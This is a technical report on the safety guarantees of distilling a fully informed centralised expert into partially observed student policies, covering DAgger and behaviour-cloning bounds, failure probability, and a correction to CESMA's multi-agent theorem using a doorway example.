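# Safety properties of distilling a centralised expert into partially observed policies

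## What a centralised expert, a local student and a safety property are

A policy is a rule that maps the information available to a machine to its next action. Engineers who build robots, driving software and teams of cooperating agents often train two kinds of policy for the same task. The centralised expert chooses its actions using the full state of the environment or the observations of every agent in the team. The local student has to act on its own observations. In distillation, the student learns to reproduce the expert's actions from this more limited information. Researchers also call this teacher–student learning, "learning by cheating" or privileged expert distillation, where privileged information means anything the expert receives in training that the student won't have when deployed.

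An expert that never hits anything may rely on facts the student cannot observe, and then no student can copy it faithfully. How much of the expert's safety the student keeps depends on which facts it cannot observe and on what "safe" means, so both need exact definitions.

### Why engineers train with more information than they deploy

Planning is easier for a policy that observes the full state. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) gives worst-case results for finding an optimal policy over a finite number of steps. The computation grows polynomially with the size of the problem when the full state is visible, essentially exponentially when part of it is hidden, and essentially doubly exponentially when the observations are split among several agents. A fully informed policy needs only one action per state, whereas a partially informed one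 needs an action for every sequence of observations it might receive, and the number of possible sequences multiplies with each step.

Nobody solves large problems optimally, so the practical advantage is learning speed. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) describes distillation as a way to separate "learning to see" from "learning to act", and points to controlled experiments in which it converged faster and more stably than reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) that had no access to the state. A simulator provides that access without extra effort. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) lists exact velocities, contact forces, object poses and terrain geometry among the quantities that a simulator exposes and a physical robot cannot measure directly.

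Sometimes the robot could obtain the full state, but only slowly. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (Boyalakuntla, Pawar and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACE, a system for a robot arm that pushes objects aside until it can grasp a target. The expert needs the position of every object, but the arm blocks the camera, so on the real robot the expert pulled the arm back to look again 16.8 times per trial on average, and a trial took 192.7 seconds. The student works from a plan computed once at the start and whatever the camera can see past the arm. It finished in 67.3 seconds and succeeded in 90% of 40 trials, against 95% for the expert.

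Computing time limits central planning for many robots. *Learning to Communicate Locally for Large-Scale Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (Vyaltsev, Sagirova and colleagues, 2026) explains that finding the best collision-free routes for a whole fleet is NP-hard. Central planners that scale to thousands of robots may return much worse routes. The paper's students each see an 11-by-11 patch of the map, exchange messages with near neighbours, and learn from about 750 million pairs of observations and expert actions. Even producing the demonstrations can take too much computing time. *GAMBIT* (2026), a planner for continuous multi-robot motion, uses its central expert only on small teams and relies on the student's network to generalise to larger ones. In such a system, nobody has observed the expert controlling teams as large as those the students will work in.

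### State, observation, history and belief

The state is everything about the present that affects what happens next. For a delivery robot in a hospital corridor, it includes the position and speed of every trolley, including those around the corner. An observation is what the sensors return at one moment, such as a single camera image. The history is the sequence of observations and actions so far. If a trolley rolled behind a pillar two seconds ago, it appears in the history but not in the current image.

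A belief is the probability distribution over hidden states given that history. Each new observation updates it by Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′) · Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

Here b is the old belief, a the action just taken, P the probability of moving from state s to s′, and O the probability of observing o in s′. A standard toy problem puts a tiger behind one of two doors and lets the agent listen before it opens one. Suppose a growl seems to come from the tiger's door four times in five. The agent's belief that the tiger is on the left starts at 1/2, rises to 0.8 after one growl from the left, and reaches 16/17, about 0.94, after two. If the agent instead hears one growl from each side, the belief returns to 1/2.

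These pieces make up a partially observed Markov decision process, or POMDP: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities P and O, a reward or cost for each step, and a horizon T, the number of steps in an episode. A single-agent expert is a function of the state, while its student is a function of the history or a recent part of it. Amato warns that a student that reacts only to the current observation can do arbitrarily worse than one with memory. The loss was moderate in TRACE, where the student's success rate in simulation fell from 90.7% to 85.8% without its recurrent memory, mostly because more trials ran out of time.

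The multi-agent form is the decentralised POMDP, or Dec-POMDP. There is still one state and one shared reward, but each agent has its own actions and observations, and all agents act at the same time. For example, when two people carry a sofa down a staircase, each sees only one end, and whether the sofa hits the wall depends on how both of them move.

In a Dec-POMDP each student i chooses its action aᵢ from its own history hᵢ, and the team's behaviour is a product policy:

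π(a₁, …, aₙ | h₁, …, hₙ) = π₁(a₁ | h₁) × … × πₙ(aₙ | hₙ)

A centralised expert is free of that restriction, since any agent's action may depend on any other agent's history. This gives it many more possible policies, even in tiny problems. If two agents each have one binary observation and two possible actions, each agent has 4 deterministic local rules, which gives 16 product policies, while a central controller can choose among 256 such rules for the pair. A centralised expert does not need to see the true state to have this freedom. In *CESMA*, Lin, Debord and colleagues (2019) trained one for teams of simulated agents, using all the agents' observations joined into one long input.

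### Behaviour cloning and DAgger

Behaviour cloning is the simpler way to distil. The expert controls the system for many episodes. At each step, the engineer records what the student would have observed and the action the expert took, then fits the student to these pairs by ordinary supervised learning. For a team, the engineer makes a separate set of pairs for each agent, matching the agent's own observations with its part of the joint action.

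The usual measure of success is the imitation error, ε, the average probability per step that the student and expert choose different actions. Behaviour cloning takes this average over the states that the expert visited. Once deployed, the student makes mistakes that lead it into states missing from the expert's demonstrations.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, designed DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation) to close that gap, and proved error bounds for it. The basic loop runs as follows:

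1. The expert controls the system, and the engineer fits a first student to the recorded actions, as in behaviour cloning.
2. The current student takes control and runs through new episodes.
3. For every state the student reaches, the expert supplies the action it would have taken there. This label serves only as a training target; the student's own action is the one that takes effect.
4. The engineer adds the new pairs to all earlier ones and fits the next student to the whole collection.
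5. After several rounds of steps 2 to 4, the engineer keeps the student that does best in validation.

In one variant, the expert takes some of the actions during the early rounds, when a poor student would otherwise fill the data with states that a better student will never visit. The loop requires an expert that can label any state on demand. It also puts partly trained students in control, which is a good reason to run it in a simulator.

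TRACE compares training on states the expert reached with training on states students reached, with the number of labels held equal. The student succeeded in 66.7% of simulated test scenes when trained on 26,373 labels from episodes the expert controlled, and in 87.8% when trained on the same number of labels from states that students had reached. More labels did not make up the difference. With 111,555 labels each, a student trained by behavioural cloning succeeded in 78.8% of scenes and one trained with DAgger succeeded in 90.7%.

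Neither procedure gives the student its own safety objective, so any caution it has comes from the labels it is trained on. *One Phase Is Enough* (2026) points out that, for robots that act on camera images, a DAgger student learns to reproduce the expert's actions and is not trained on its own task return. In TRACE, the penalty for pushing objects out of the workspace appears only in the expert's reward.

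### Three kinds of safety property

*Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) ranks safety requirements by strength, from encouraging a system to satisfy a constraint, to satisfying it with a stated probability, to guaranteeing it at all times. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) explains how such requirements relate to each other. Three versions of these requirements matter for distillation.

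Low expected cost puts a limit d on the average total of some per-step cost c:

E[c(s₁, a₁) + … + c(s_T, a_T)] ≤ d

Low failure probability limits the chance that an episode ever enters an unsafe state:

P(sₜ is unsafe for some t ≤ T) ≤ δ

A hard invariant requires every state to lie in the safe set at every step, whatever disturbances the designer's model allows.

Expected cost and failure probability can differ because cost counts every unsafe step, while failure probability counts only whether an episode contains one. Let c be 1 in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere. One policy spends a single step in the unsafe region in every episode. Another spends 100 steps there in one episode out of 100 and none in the rest. Both have an expected cost of 1, but their failure probabilities are 100% and 1%. The probability of ever being unsafe is at most the expected number of unsafe steps, which Wachi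 and colleagues derive by adding up the probabilities for the separate steps. An expected count of 0.01 therefore guarantees a failure probability of at most 1%, while an expected count of 1 guarantees nothing. If an episode can incur the cost only once, for example because it ends at the first crash, the two quantities are equal. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) uses this equality in its proof.

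Brunke and colleagues state their probabilistic constraint for each time step separately, so the probability of failure over a whole run can be much higher than at any one step. A policy that is safe with probability 99% at each of 100 steps has about a 63% chance of failing at least once if the failures are independent, and anywhere from a 1% to a 100% chance if they are not.

Average return, the quantity that most reinforcement learning maximises, is an even weaker guide because it mixes safety with everything else. A courier robot might earn 10 points per delivery and lose 100 for a collision. A fast policy collides in one run out of 200 and averages 9.45 points. A slow policy never collides but earns only 9 points per delivery. The fast policy has the higher return, but it fails any limit on failure probability below 0.5% and breaks the invariant. A penalty above 190 would reverse the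 ranking, but the designer would have to know the collision rates beforehand to choose it.

Measured results show the same thing. TRACE's student succeeded in 90.7% of simulated scenes, compared with 43.4% for blindly replaying the initial plan, but its workspace violation rate was slightly higher, at 7.2% compared with 6.3%. The behaviour-cloned student also succeeded more often than blind replay, at 66.7%, but its violation rate was 15.3%.

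Trials cannot establish a hard invariant. On the physical robot, TRACE had no workspace violations in 40 trials. If the trials were independent, that result is still compatible, at the 95% level, with a true violation rate of about 7%, roughly the rate in simulation. Showing that violations never occur requires an argument from a model of the system. Control barrier functions are one common tool for such an argument. They are non-negative in the safe set and restrict actions so that they stay non-negative. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends hard constraints where a single violation would be catastrophic, as with collisions in driving, but notes that they require an accurate model and a tolerance for conservative behaviour.

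### Safe agents and safe joint actions

In a team, some constraints concern one agent and others concern several at once. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) formalises the individual kind by assigning each agent a cost that depends on the state and that agent's own action. This works well for a speed limit but poorly for collisions, which can depend on the actions of several agents. For example, two cars on either side of an empty middle lane may be about to merge into the same gap. In that state, either car can merge safely if the other stays put, but it is dangerous for both to merge. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) accordingly treats "no collisions among any robots" as a global constraint.

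No list of permitted actions per car can express that constraint exactly. If both lists include "merge", they allow the crash, and if one list omits it, that car is never allowed to merge, even when the gap is free. Testing one student while experts drive the other cars cannot show that the students satisfy the constraint together, because distillation replaces all the policies and their errors can coincide.

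### The doorway example

A doorway wide enough for one robot is the simplest case of this kind. *Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (Chandra, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a resource with a capacity of one. When two similar robots approach it symmetrically, "A first" and "B first" are equally good solutions, and the robots can deadlock or oscillate unless some mechanism breaks the symmetry.

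Robots A and B stand on opposite sides of such a doorway. Each chooses "go" or "wait", and both choose at the same moment. One encounter lasts one step.

| Robot A | Robot B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| go | wait | A passes |
| wait | go | B passes |
| wait | wait | nobody passes; time lost, no damage |
| go | go | collision |

A priority bit breaks the symmetry. It is drawn afresh for each encounter and is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The centralised expert observes the bit, then sends A through and holds B back if the bit is 0, or does the reverse if it is 1. The expert never produces a collision or a deadlock. Each local student observes only its own position, which at the doorway is the same in every encounter, and the two robots exchange no messages.

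## What DAgger's error bound guarantees about a student's failures

The doorway encounter lasts one step, so a wrong choice there cannot affect later steps. Most tasks run for hundreds of steps, and a mistake at one of them changes which states the student reaches next. Ross and colleagues give two bounds on how far such mistakes can raise the student's expected total cost over an episode, J(student), above the expert's. Both assume a cost between 0 and 1 at every step. One bound uses εₑ, the average imitation error over the states the expert visits, and the other uses εₛ, the average over the states the student visits.

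J(student) ≤ J(expert) + T²·εₑ

J(student) ≤ J(expert) + u·T·εₛ

The first bound is the guarantee for behaviour cloning, which Ross and Bagnell had proved a year earlier. The second bound holds for any student, however it was trained, and DAgger is a way to find a student with a small εₛ.

The new quantity, u, called the recoverability, is the most that one wrong action can add to future cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Let Q(s, a) be the expected cost from state s to the end of the episode if the first action is a and the expert chooses all the others. Then u is the largest value of Q(s, a) − Q(s, expert's action) over all actions and all states the student can reach. The lecture notes *DAgger & Covariate Shift in IL* (Bagnell, Duisterhof and colleagues, 2025) compare a walker on a wide, flat field with one on a narrow mountain ridge. Both may take a wrong step 10% of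 the time, but u is small on the field and very large on the ridge. In the worst case u is as large as T, and the second bound then grows as fast as the first. But u stays small if the expert can return to its usual states within a few steps, and in some physical systems errors shrink instead of adding up.

### Swapping the student for the expert one step at a time

The proof of the second bound uses a chain of hybrid policies. For an episode of three steps, write E where the expert acts and S where the student acts:

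EEE → SEE → SSE → SSS

The chain starts with the expert's policy and ends with the student's, so the student's excess cost is the sum of the three changes along it. For example, the student takes the first step in both SEE and SSE, so both reach step 2 with the distribution of states that the student's own behaviour produces. The expert then acts at step 2 in SEE and the student does in SSE, and the expert finishes both episodes. The cost changes only if the two would choose different actions at step 2, and then it rises by at most u. The change from SEE to SSE is therefore at most u times the probability that they disagree at step 2, on the student's states. Summing over all T steps bounds the excess cost by u times the expected number of disagreements in an episode, which is u·T·εₛ.

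Swapping from the other end shows where T² comes from:

EEE → EES → ESS → SSS

The expert now controls every step before the swap, so the disagreements occur on the expert's states, where behaviour cloning measures them. But the student then finishes the episode, and one disagreement may lead to mistakes at every remaining step. Bagnell and colleagues add up those remaining steps and get εₑ·T(T − 1)/2.

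Errors can grow this fast. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. In training it receives the correct previous item and errs with probability ε, but in use it relies on its own last prediction. With T = 1,000 and ε = 0.0001, the formula for this example gives about 47 expected mistakes, compared with 0.1 if errors occurred independently at the same rate.

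### How DAgger finds a student with a small error on its own states

Each round of DAgger produces a student, and any policy can be scored by how often it would disagree with the expert in the states that student visits. The next student is the policy with the lowest average disagreement across all rounds so far. This strategy is known in online learning as follow-the-leader, and under suitable conditions it has "no regret". This means that over many rounds, the students' average disagreement, each measured on its own states, approaches the average disagreement of the best single policy on those same states. At least one student must do as well as the students' average, so if the best policy's average disagreement is small, at least one student has a small εₛ.

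The guarantee needs several conditions:

- The cost of each step lies between 0 and 1.
- The training loss is never smaller than the disagreement rate, and it is strongly convex, or else the engineer uses some other training method with the no-regret property. A neural network's loss is not convex in its weights, so for most modern students this is an assumption about how training turns out.
- There are enough rounds: on the order of uT, ignoring logarithmic factors, with unlimited episodes in each. With a fixed number of episodes per round, the requirement rises to the order of u²T².
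- Some policy that the student could adopt agrees with the expert on nearly all the states that the whole sequence of students visited.
- The promise covers some student in the sequence, which may not be the last. The engineer has to find it by validation, or pick one at random at the start of each episode.

*Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning* (Li and Zhang, 2024) states the result in a form that separates the fourth condition from the others. The excess cost is at most uT times the sum of the best available policy's error and the average regret. More training reduces the regret, but reducing the best policy's error requires a richer set of policies or better observations. That error remains as a floor when CESMA applies the bound to teams. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) also stresses that the bounds depend on an achievable loss at the visited states and do not guarantee performance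 from finite data.

### From total cost to failure probability

To apply the bound to safety, charge 1 at the first unsafe state of an episode and 0 everywhere else, so that J equals the failure probability. (The state needs a flag that records whether a failure has already happened.) No action can add more than 1 to an episode's total, so u is at most 1. It is now the largest rise in the probability of failure that one wrong action can cause when the expert takes over afterwards. The bound becomes:

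P(student fails) ≤ P(expert fails) + u·T·εₛ

For an episode of 1,000 steps, it gives these values:

| u | εₛ | Most that the student's failure probability can exceed the expert's |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 100 percentage points, which is no guarantee at all |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 10 points |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 1 point |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.1 points |

A student that agrees with its expert 99.9% of the time would look excellent on most measures of imitation, but the bound gives no guarantee of its safety where a single mistake can be fatal. The bound also weakens as tasks get longer. An hour of driving at ten decisions per second has 36,000 steps, so with u = 1, the bound can guarantee that the student's failure rate is less than one percentage point above the expert's only if they disagree less than once in 3.6 million steps.

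With continuous actions such as steering angles and motor torques, the disagreement rate is close to 1 because a student almost never reproduces the expert's action exactly. Li and Zhang's definition handles this by letting the extra cost grow in proportion to the distance between the two actions. For failure probability, the constant of proportionality depends on the expert's safety margin. If every action within a distance m of the expert's is harmless, 1/m is always large enough. An expert that keeps well clear of obstacles is therefore easier to copy safely than one that passes within centimetres of them, even if neither ever hits anything.

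Taken literally, the convergence theorem gives a very weak guarantee about failures. Its short form ends in "+ O(1)", which matters little when costs run up to T but can be too large for a useful bound on a probability. The long form shows that, if the expert controls only the first of N rounds and the loss never exceeds 1, one of the terms in that constant is 2uT/N. With u = 1 and T = 1,000, this term falls below one percentage point only after 200,000 rounds. Ross and colleagues ran 20 rounds in their experiments, and Boyalakuntla and colleagues used three for TRACE.

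Engineers can avoid these leftover terms by measuring εₛ directly on a finished student, but this is seldom the most efficient test. To show with 95% confidence that εₛ is below 0.0001, they would need about 30,000 independent states without a disagreement. With u = 1 and T = 1,000, that would only limit the excess failure probability to 10 percentage points. Running 29 episodes without a failure shows, with the same confidence, that the failure probability itself is below 10%. The bound is more useful for explaining which quantities matter, or when a model of the system shows that u is tiny. Sampling alone cannot establish u, because u is a maximum over every state the student can reach.

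### Behaviour cloning also gets a linear bound for failures

The quadratic bound makes behaviour cloning look far worse than DAgger, but for failure probability the square disappears. Imagine running the expert and the student side by side from the same starting state, with the same random events in both runs. As long as they choose the same actions, the two runs are identical. If the student fails and the expert doesn't, they must have disagreed at some step, and the first disagreement happened in a state that the expert's run had also reached. The probability of a disagreement somewhere along the expert's run is at most the sum of the probabilities for the separate steps, so:

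P(student fails) ≤ P(expert fails) + T·εₑ

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove the general result that the excess cost is at most R times the probability that an episode contains any disagreement, where R is the largest total cost an episode can have. If every step can cost 1, then R = T, which gives the second factor of T. If only the first failure in an episode costs 1, then R = 1.

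DAgger's formula therefore gives it no advantage when u = 1. Its advantage comes from small values of u and from measuring errors in the states the student actually visits. Suppose a car makes one steering error in 10% of its 1,000-step episodes. Each further step without a correction adds two percentage points to the probability that even the expert could no longer save the car, so u = 0.02. A cloned student that has never practised corrections keeps drifting for 50 steps and crashes. Its error on the expert's states is only 0.0001, because it disagrees with the expert there once in every ten episodes. On its own states it disagrees 50 times as often, and both bounds give an excess failure probability of 10 percentage points. A DAgger student that makes the same first error but corrects it at the next step has εₛ = 0.0001, so its excess failure probability is at most 0.2 percentage points.

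Ross and colleagues saw this pattern in Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track floating in space. Each lap gave about 1,000 training examples. Cloning a human driver did not improve with more laps, because nearly all the laps were alike and contained few recoveries. After 15 rounds, the DAgger student never fell off the track, while a student trained with an earlier interactive method still fell about twice per lap after 20. In TRACE, the first DAgger round raised success by 20.4 percentage points. The second and third added 2.0 and 1.7 points, and both 95% confidence intervals include zero. It seems that a few rounds, far fewer than the theorem requires, can supply most of the missing recoveries.

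Their other game, Super Mario Bros., used the kind of expert this report is about, a planner that had access to the game's full internal state and could simulate the exact consequences of its actions. The student saw little more than a grid of cells around Mario and some recent history. Students trained by behaviour cloning often got stuck against obstacles, because the planner always jumped well before reaching one and so never demonstrated how to get free. Students trained with DAgger learned to get free, but the best one still averaged a distance of only 3,030 on stages about 4,200 to 4,300 long.

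### Rare states, unequal mistakes and unsafe experts

A student can have a low average error and still get one situation wrong every time. Suppose one episode in ten includes a junction where turning left causes a crash. The student always turns left there and otherwise copies the expert perfectly. With T = 1,000, its error is 0.0001 and its excess failure probability is 10%, the value in the table. The bound holds even though the student crashes whenever it reaches the junction. If the junction appeared in only one episode out of 10,000, the student might finish training and validation without encountering it.

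DAgger also gives every disagreement the same weight. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, describe a student learning to drive near a cliff. Once the car has gone over the edge, the expert's advice is to go straight, which is easy to copy, so a student that drives off immediately could have a low imitation error. In their alternative, AggreVaTe, the student drives until a random moment and tries an action, then the expert takes over and the algorithm records the cost of the rest of the episode. If only a first failure incurs a cost, the student learns how much each action raises the probability of failing, so a fatal mistake counts for more than a harmless one.

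That remedy still relies on the student driving roughly as well as the expert from then on. Ross and Bagnell illustrate the problem with two roads to the same goal. The short road is narrow, with cliffs on either side, and the long one is safe. The expert can drive the short road without trouble, but no available student can stay on it. AggreVaTe still trains the student to take the short road, because it scores each action by what happens when the expert continues, and the student eventually falls. A local student may be less skilled than the expert because it cannot see something that the expert can. The bounds still apply, since Ross and Bagnell's derivations do not require full observability, but the missing information causes disagreements with the expert that no training can remove.

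Every bound here takes the expert's own failure rate as a baseline and limits only how much worse the student can be. If the expert crashes in 2% of episodes, a perfect copy will too. The bounds allow for a student that is safer than the expert, for instance because it stops when the expert would have taken a risk, but ordinary DAgger training would count that stop as an error.

### Failures while the student collects data

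DAgger's error bound does not limit the number of crashes during training. Crashes are costly for physical robots, so researchers have looked for rules that determine when a student may act. *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2016) introduced SafeDAgger, in which a second policy predicts, without querying the expert, whether the student's action differs from the expert's by more than a set threshold.

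Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018) argue in *EnsembleDAgger* that any single threshold is too strict far from danger and too loose close to it. They train several networks on the same task and let the student act only if its action is close to the expert's and the networks agree closely with each other. Disagreement between the networks suggests an unfamiliar state. The rule relies on experts keeping away from danger, which makes unfamiliar states more likely to be dangerous. It would work badly with an expert that routinely passes close to obstacles. *Physical AI* describes later variants in which the robot asks for help in new or risky states (ThriftyDAgger) or a human decides when to step in (HG-DAgger).

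Letting the expert take over to protect the student weakens the theoretical guarantee. Ross and colleagues consider an expert that takes control at each step with probability β. Over T steps, the distribution of states in the data can then differ from the student's own by up to 2Tβ, on a scale where 2 means no overlap. For T = 1,000, this bound is useless once β reaches 0.001. Their proof therefore needs the expert's average share of control to shrink towards zero, so the student must eventually act without the expert's protection.

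### What later theory changed about horizon and interaction

The contrast between T² and uT was long the standard reason to prefer interaction. Foster and colleagues showed in 2024 that much of it comes from the older analysis. They study behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a student heavily for giving the expert's action a low probability. Suppose the expert is deterministic and belongs to the set Π of policies that the student can represent. After n expert episodes, with probability at least 1 − δ, the excess cost is at most:

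8R·log(2|Π|/δ)/n

The bound does not depend on the horizon, because the proof bounds the probability that the student and expert disagree at any point in an episode instead of adding up a probability for each step. For failures R = 1, so with a million candidate policies and δ = 0.05, about 14,000 expert episodes bring the excess failure probability below one percentage point, whether an episode has a hundred steps or a hundred thousand. Foster and colleagues also prove that no interactive method can do better in general without further assumptions about Π. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, lengthening episodes from 50 to 500 steps did not noticeably widen the gap between student and expert.

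Interaction regains some of its advantage if we count labels instead of episodes. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (Li and Zhang, 2024) analyses a version of DAgger that asks the expert about one state per round. With N labels, its excess cost is on the order of uT·log|Π|/N, compared with RT·log|Π|/N for behaviour cloning. Interaction therefore needs fewer labels whenever u is smaller than R, and remains worthwhile until an interactive label costs about R/u times as much as an ordinary one. For failures with u = 0.01, that factor is 100. If the expert is a program in a simulator, the two kinds of label probably cost about the same, so the case for DAgger is fairly strong.

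Noise in the expert's actions is another reason to interact. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu et al., 2026) considers a good expert whose recorded actions are sometimes replaced by random ones, and a student that should match the expert without the noise. The number of demonstrations that behaviour cloning needs grows exponentially with the horizon, while the paper's interactive method needs a number that grows polynomially. This difference is plausible because long demonstrations are rarely free of noise. If 1% of actions are noise, only about one 1,000-step episode in 23,000 has none. An interactive student visits states through its own actions, so a noisy label affects what it learns about one state without changing which states it visits in the rest of the episode.

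These results all assume that the student could represent the clean expert exactly. A local student whose expert has extra information usually can't. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, name partial observability and privileged information among the causes of this mismatch, and show that it can make errors grow with the horizon again. They measure a policy's error by its squared Hellinger distance from the expert, which captures how much their distributions over whole episodes differ. The error of behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss can exceed that of the best policy available to the student by a factor that grows at least in proportion to T. The same is true of any method that adds up a separate loss for each step, including the usual interactive ones. A different estimator avoids the growth, but it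 is impractical to compute.

By that measure, DAgger would not solve the problem. Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* that such distances can be too pessimistic because they ignore which differences from the expert affect the reward. They trained language models by reinforcement learning, then used each one to teach a copy of its starting model, which ensured that the student could represent its teacher. Students given ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's answers matched the teacher on arithmetic puzzles and mathematics problems, and interaction brought no further improvement. When the teacher for grade-school mathematics was DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a much stronger model, fine-tuned students performed well below it.

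In their theory, interaction helps even in single-step tasks, where errors cannot compound. A teacher may rarely demonstrate the solutions that its student is able to learn, but an interactive student can try those solutions and see what probability the teacher assigns them. This works if the teacher's probabilities agree with the true reward, or disagree with it only in ways that the student cannot reproduce. For safety, the teacher would have to favour the safer of the actions that the student can actually carry out, which the expert on the narrow road does not do.

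Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, go further and do not require the student to be able to represent the expert's policy. Their algorithm, OVI, needs only a model that can represent Q, the expected result of each action when the expert continues. It learns from the expert's actions in states that the student visits, without observing rewards. In simulated control tasks it outperformed both behaviour cloning and DAgger, by the largest margin when the student's network was much smaller than the expert's. They also prove that this weaker requirement is not enough for any method that learns only from recorded demonstrations. However, a missing sensor limits a student differently from a small network. Q depends on the full state, and if a safe state and a dangerous one produce the same observations, a network of any size has to give them the same value.

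## CESMA: the bound applied to a team with local observations

In a team, much of what one student cannot observe is visible to its teammates. Lin and colleagues built CESMA (Centralized Expert Supervises Multi-Agents) for this setting and extended DAgger's bound to teams. Their first theorem contains an error that matters for safety, because it turns a lower bound on the imitation error into an upper bound on the cost.

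### One network with disconnected parts

CESMA trains its joint expert by ordinary reinforcement learning, then treats the whole team as a single student. This student can be thought of as a neural network with a separate, unconnected column for each agent, which maps that agent's observation to its action. DAgger then runs as usual, with one shared dataset from which each agent learns its own part of the joint action.

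DAgger's proof places no condition on the student's internal structure, so it also covers a network with missing connections. The restriction to local observations affects the bound only through the error of the best available policy, ε_N. This is the smallest average mismatch that any single team of local students could achieve on the states visited during all N rounds of training.

A mismatch here is any step where the joint action differs from the expert's, so one wrong agent is enough to cause it. If eight agents each agree with the expert 99% of the time, the team can disagree with it on up to 8% of steps (7.7% if the errors are independent). Larger teams therefore need more accurate members to keep the same guarantee.

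### One observation, two correct actions

Lin and colleagues define what they call the "partial observability problem of decentralization". It arises when agent i observes the same thing in two situations, but the other agents' observations differ and the expert's action changes with them:

π*(o₁, …, oᵢ, …, o_M) ≠ π*(o′₁, …, oᵢ, …, o′_M)

In the doorway example, suppose robot A can read the priority bit and robot B cannot. B observes the same thing in every encounter, but the expert sends it through in half of them and holds it back in the other half. Whatever B does, it agrees with the expert at most half the time.

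If neither robot can read the bit, as in the original example, the minimum joint mismatch is also 1/2 per encounter. Let A go with probability p and B with probability q. The pair then matches the expert with probability [p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)]/2, which never exceeds 1/2. Longer training can't reduce the mismatch below 1/2, because further rounds of DAgger only add more copies of the same contradictory labels.

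A and B can reach that minimum if A always goes and B always waits. This pair of policies ignores the priority bit and never causes a collision. Other pairs do cause collisions, and students that randomise independently have a further mismatch, which *Multi-Agent Coordination via Support-Preserving Distillation* (2026) calls the strict-product gap.

### What Theorem 1 proves

The theorem in the 2019 preprint assumes that the imitation error is at least some number c_p in every round and for every possible team of students. From this it concludes that training produces a team with

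J(students) ≤ J(expert) + T·ε_N + O(1) ≤ J(expert) + T·c_p + O(1)

The first inequality is DAgger's guarantee without the factor u. For the second, the proof uses the assumption in the wrong direction. The second inequality holds only if ε_N is at most c_p, but the assumption applies to every team, including the best one, so it implies that ε_N is at least c_p.

As written, the assumption makes c_p a lower bound on the error rate. An error rate is never negative, so c_p = 0 satisfies the assumption in every problem, and the theorem would then imply that any team can match its expert to within a constant. The doorway example contradicts this. If T encounters occur in sequence and each joint action that violates the priority bit adds 1 to the cost, the expert's cost is 0 and every team of local students has an average cost of at least T/2. A lower bound on the error allows the error to be much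 larger, so it cannot bound the cost from above.

The bound also gives no lower limit on the cost. If only collisions incur a cost, the pair of policies in which A always goes first has an imitation error of 1/2 but a cost of zero, contrary to Lin and colleagues' conclusion that decentralising a policy always carries a cost of partial observability.

Alternatively, c_p can be read the way the proof uses it, as an upper bound on the best achievable error. The second inequality is then correct and useful. But showing that c_p is such a bound requires finding a team of local students whose average mismatch is at most c_p on the states that the whole sequence of students visited. This c_p also includes error from every other obstacle to imitation, such as a network that is too small, so it no longer measures only the error due to local observation.

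The published version, *Decentralized Multi-Agents by Imitation of a Centralized Controller* (Lin, Debord and colleagues, 2021), corrects the main statement. It restores the factor u, bounds the loss of reward by u·T·ε_N plus a constant, and notes that this gap may never vanish. The confusion remains in an appendix, where the error is again at least C_p, but the paper infers that the students are guaranteed to lose at most T·C_p, without u. A later sentence puts the total reward within C_p of the expert's, omitting T as well. The lower bound on the error actually implies that the theorem can never guarantee a loss smaller than u·T·C_p, apart from the constant. This limits the strength of the guarantee, but we can infer little from it about how well a particular team will do.

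Ross and colleagues leave out u when the cost of each step never exceeds the imitation loss at that step, which is legitimate because the costs can then be added up. Leaving it out is also harmless when u is at most 1, as it is if only the first failure in an episode counts. CESMA's navigation task is different, because a wrong push leaves an agent off course, and the extra distance adds to the team's cost at every step until the agent gets back.

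The form without u is therefore valid for failure probability, but a floor soon makes it useless. With u = 1 and a floor of 1/2, the bound allows a 50% chance of collision after one doorway encounter and 100% after two, even before adding the constant. The bound can still be useful if u is small. If the robots enter the doorway slowly enough that the expert could nearly always back one of them out, a wrong choice adds little to the chance of a collision, so frequent disagreement does much less harm.

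### Messages that remove the floor

Theorem 2 in both versions of the paper gives a condition under which communication solves the problem. If agent i has the same observation in two situations but the expert's joint action differs between them, the messages agent i receives must differ too. Agent i then never has the same input with two different labels, so a rule exists that always gives the right action. *RAIL* (2026) states the corresponding condition for a single student. The imitation gap is zero if, given what the student observes, the expert's action does not depend on anything else the expert observes.

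The trivial solution is for every agent to send its whole observation to all the others, which gives each student the expert's input. Much smaller messages are often enough. For example, if robot A can read the priority bit, a one-bit message to B removes the floor.

The condition is stricter than necessary. It requires agent i to receive a different message whenever any agent's action changes, so in a fleet of 100 robots, robot 1 would need a different message when robot 57 turns left. The proof only requires the message to differ when agent i's own action should change.

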